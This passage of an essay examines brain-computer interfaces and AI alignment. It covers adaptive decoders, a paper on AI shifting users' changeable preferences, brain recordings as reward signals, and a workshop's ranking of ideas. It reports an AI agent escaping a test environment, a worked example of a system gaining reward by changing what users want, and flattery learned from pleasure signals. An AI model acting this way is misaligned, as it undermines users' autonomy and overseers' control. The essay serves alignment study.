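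Chasnov's volunteers did better with a faster machine as long as its rule stayed fixed, but did worse with one that adjusted its rule to serve its own objective. Speed alone is therefore not the danger. An AI that answers instantly and does only what it was asked could leave its user in charge, while a slower one with a good model of the user might not.

The other way to close the gap is to hold the AI back. Constantin reports that OpenAI's November proposal would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. The company adds that an agent's escape from a test environment led it to halt work on its strongest models for a time in September, including both training and tests, and that this set it back against competitors. It has not said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. If companies agreed on such limits, better interfaces might help people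 get more out of the AI that was allowed, but the limits, not the interfaces, would keep the gap small.

### When the machine changes what the person wants

The proposals so far treat the person's wishes as hard to read but fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lets them change. Mathematical models of an AI's decisions usually include a reward function, which scores each step from one situation to the next. The paper replaces this with a family of functions, written *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s* is the present situation, *a* the AI's action, *s*′ the situation that results and θ the person's current preferences. The AI's actions can change θ, so the person can score the same event high before the change and low afterwards, or the reverse.

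Suppose someone has an interface that can answer friends' messages. At first they like writing their own replies, which they would rate 8 out of 10 for each month they did so, and dislike the machine's, which they would rate 3. After a month of letting the machine do it, they feel differently. They now rate the machine's replies 9 and think of writing their own as a chore, worth 4. Over a year, the totals are:

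| | By the earlier preferences | By the later preferences | By whatever they prefer each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| They write their own replies | 96 | 48 | 96 |
| The machine writes them | 36 | 108 | 102 |

The user at first wants the machine to leave their replies alone, but is later glad that it took them over. A system that tries to please the user each month will take over the replies, because eleven very good months outweigh one bad one. It scores higher by changing what the user wants than by serving the preferences they started with. Nobody has deceived the user, who would recommend the product at the end of the year.

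Favoring the user's earlier preferences is not a general solution, since people often want to change and are right to. Someone who finds poetry dull may later be grateful to a teacher who persisted. A system that acted only when every version of the user would approve would avoid bad changes but also most good ones. The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

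This problem would exist without brain interfaces, but a merger makes it harder to state and to solve. If the AI really became part of the person, its preferences would be among the person's preferences. They could then come to match the rest of the person's preferences because the AI had changed, the person had changed, or both had. Just as many pairs of encoder and decoder put a cursor on the target, many pairs of person and AI would agree with each other, including some that the person would have rejected at the start.

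How much this matters depends on how easily people's preferences change. If weakly held preferences change most, as the experiments on faces and political views suggest, a preference about replying to friends is more at risk than a deep commitment. It would help to agree on goals beforehand and spend time without the device, as suggested for brain stimulation, but a device that had become part of someone's thinking would be hard to put aside for a week.

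### Where cursors and prosthetic arms stop being a guide

Most of the machines in the experiments were very unlike a capable AI. A linear decoder has no plans, cannot tell a test from ordinary use and gains nothing by misleading its user. Engineers built nearly all of these systems to help, and researchers designed the exceptions to pursue a different goal. The good safety record of decoders is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent would behave well in the same position.

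For the same reason, the experiments may understate how well a machine could steer people. The machine in the mouse game adjusted a single number and needed only ten rounds. An AI that could plan ahead, remember each user for years and choose its words would have many more ways to steer people. But users outside the laboratory can talk to each other, read about what a product does and switch it off.

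The comparison can also be unfair to AI. Merel's decoder could not distinguish a user's strategy from their goal, but a language model could generate a clarifying question. It could also state its interpretation of what the user meant, draw on a record of their earlier complaints, and flag its uncertainty. Many of the ambiguities in cursor control arise because the cursor is the only channel between user and decoder. This gives some hope for AI that learns from people, although it supports conversation at least as much as reading brains.

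The successes deserve as much weight as the failures. Slow updates gave volunteers better control than fast ones, rare recalibration left Cybathlon pilots a stable decoder to learn, and Isa's algorithm found what was best for people from their actions alone. The man with ALS changed how he spoke because it suited him, and his decoder adapted. Two learners can therefore settle on an arrangement that suits the human. Nothing obvious prevents designers of more capable systems from copying these features. Conduit, for instance, could leave automatic sending off by default, keep a readable record of every decoded instruction and let users decide when the decoder changes.

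Those designs worked partly because someone could tell whether they were working. A user can see whether a cursor has reached its target, and can reject a sentence that isn't what he meant to say. People increasingly want AI for work whose quality they can't judge so easily. An interface that lets users approve each step gives them little protection unless they understand the step.

### Brain data without a merger

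Researchers could use brain recordings to improve AI without connecting anyone to it permanently. Volunteers would read an AI's answers while a headset or scanner recorded their brain responses, and developers would train the system on the recordings and the volunteers' ratings. A read-only device would be enough, and the AI would not need to feel like part of the person using it.

Brain recordings are attractive because a rating leaves out a lot of information. Someone who clicks on the better of two answers provides one bit, whether they loved it, found both useless or guessed. A recording might distinguish these cases. At the 2023 workshop, 16 researchers and specialists considered several versions of this idea, including a large collection of brain recordings labelled with the values they were thought to reflect, and a reward signal for AI based on measurements of well-being across all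 of humanity. One suggestion was to let an AI test people's responses to hypothetical actions as it learned, which would turn the training signal back into a closed loop.

Before a recording can serve as a reward, someone has to establish what it means, most obviously by asking people how they feel. A decoder trained on their answers then reproduces the errors in them. It may also reward the wrong thing. An AI trained on signs of pleasure would learn to please people, who already tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them. Signs of confidence would be no safer, because Cortese's volunteers became more confident without becoming more accurate.

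Brain recordings should be compared with other ways of spending the same money. Asking volunteers to rate answers out of ten, or to explain their choice, also provides more than one bit and costs much less than a scanner. A good test would collect ratings and recordings on one day, then ask the same people again a week later, after they had had time to think. The recordings would be worth having if they predicted these considered judgements better than a longer questionnaire did.

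The workshop's participants ranked six groups of ideas, which also included enhancing humans, cyborgism and copying whole brains into computers. They judged that the ideas likely to help alignment most were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, since they did not expect it to have a large effect even if it took a long time. The exercise lasted only two hours, and the organisers ranked the costs quickly themselves because no participant volunteered. Still, the concern about time is hard to dismiss, because better brain recording needs new hardware, safety testing and regulatory approval, while software can improve within months. The participants worried that the most useful devices would arrive after the AI they were supposed to help align.
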